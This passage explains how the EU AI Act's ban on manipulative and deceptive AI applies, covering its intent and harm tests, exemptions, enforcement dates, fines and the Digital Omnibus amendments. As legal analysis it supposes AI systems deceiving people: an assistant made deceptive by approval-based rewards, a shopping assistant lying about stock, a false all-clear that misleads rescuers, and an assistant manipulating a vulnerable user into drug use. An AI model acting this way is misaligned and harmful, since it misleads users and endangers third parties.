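The words "objective" and "effect" are alternatives, so the ban may cover misspecification as well as misuse. A company that builds a program to deceive customers has a prohibited objective if the other conditions hold. A developer who rewards approval and accidentally gets a deceptive assistant may be liable for its effect. The Future of Privacy Forum says that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate people, although the word "purposefully" seems to imply that intent is required. However, *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes Recital 28 of the Act's preamble, which warns that AI "can also be misused" for manipulation, exploitation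 and social control.

The harm threshold leaves many lies legal. A white lie about a blocked door would probably fall outside the ban if nobody was harmed, and so would a shopping assistant's false claim that a cheap item is out of stock. A false all-clear that leads rescuers to miss a victim is more serious, since the Act also counts harm to third parties. The ban would fairly clearly cover an assistant that manipulates a vulnerable user into taking drugs. The provision has no explicit exception for lies that benefit more people than they hurt, so it doesn't simply follow the greater-good argument.

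*Recital 29* says that the prohibition should not affect lawful medical treatment, for example with the patient's explicit consent, or common and legitimate advertising that complies with the law. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Act also doesn't apply to research, development or testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in the real world. The law therefore mostly lets researchers decide whether to publish deceptive planners.

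The Commission issued its guidelines on 4 February 2025 (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*). They aren't binding, so courts may interpret the provision differently.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum says authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

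According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*, the Commission's AI Office handles enforcement for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover most other systems. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could be important because people who are deceived may not know it.

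The Omnibus also added a stricter test for providers, but only for systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that, since 2 December 2026, a provider can break the law without intending such output if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. If lawmakers extended this test to deception, a company selling a planner with a truth rule that users could switch off would have to show how it prevented them from using the planner to lie. Courts would also have to decide whether rewriting a few lines of the planner's search code counts as a significant technical modification.
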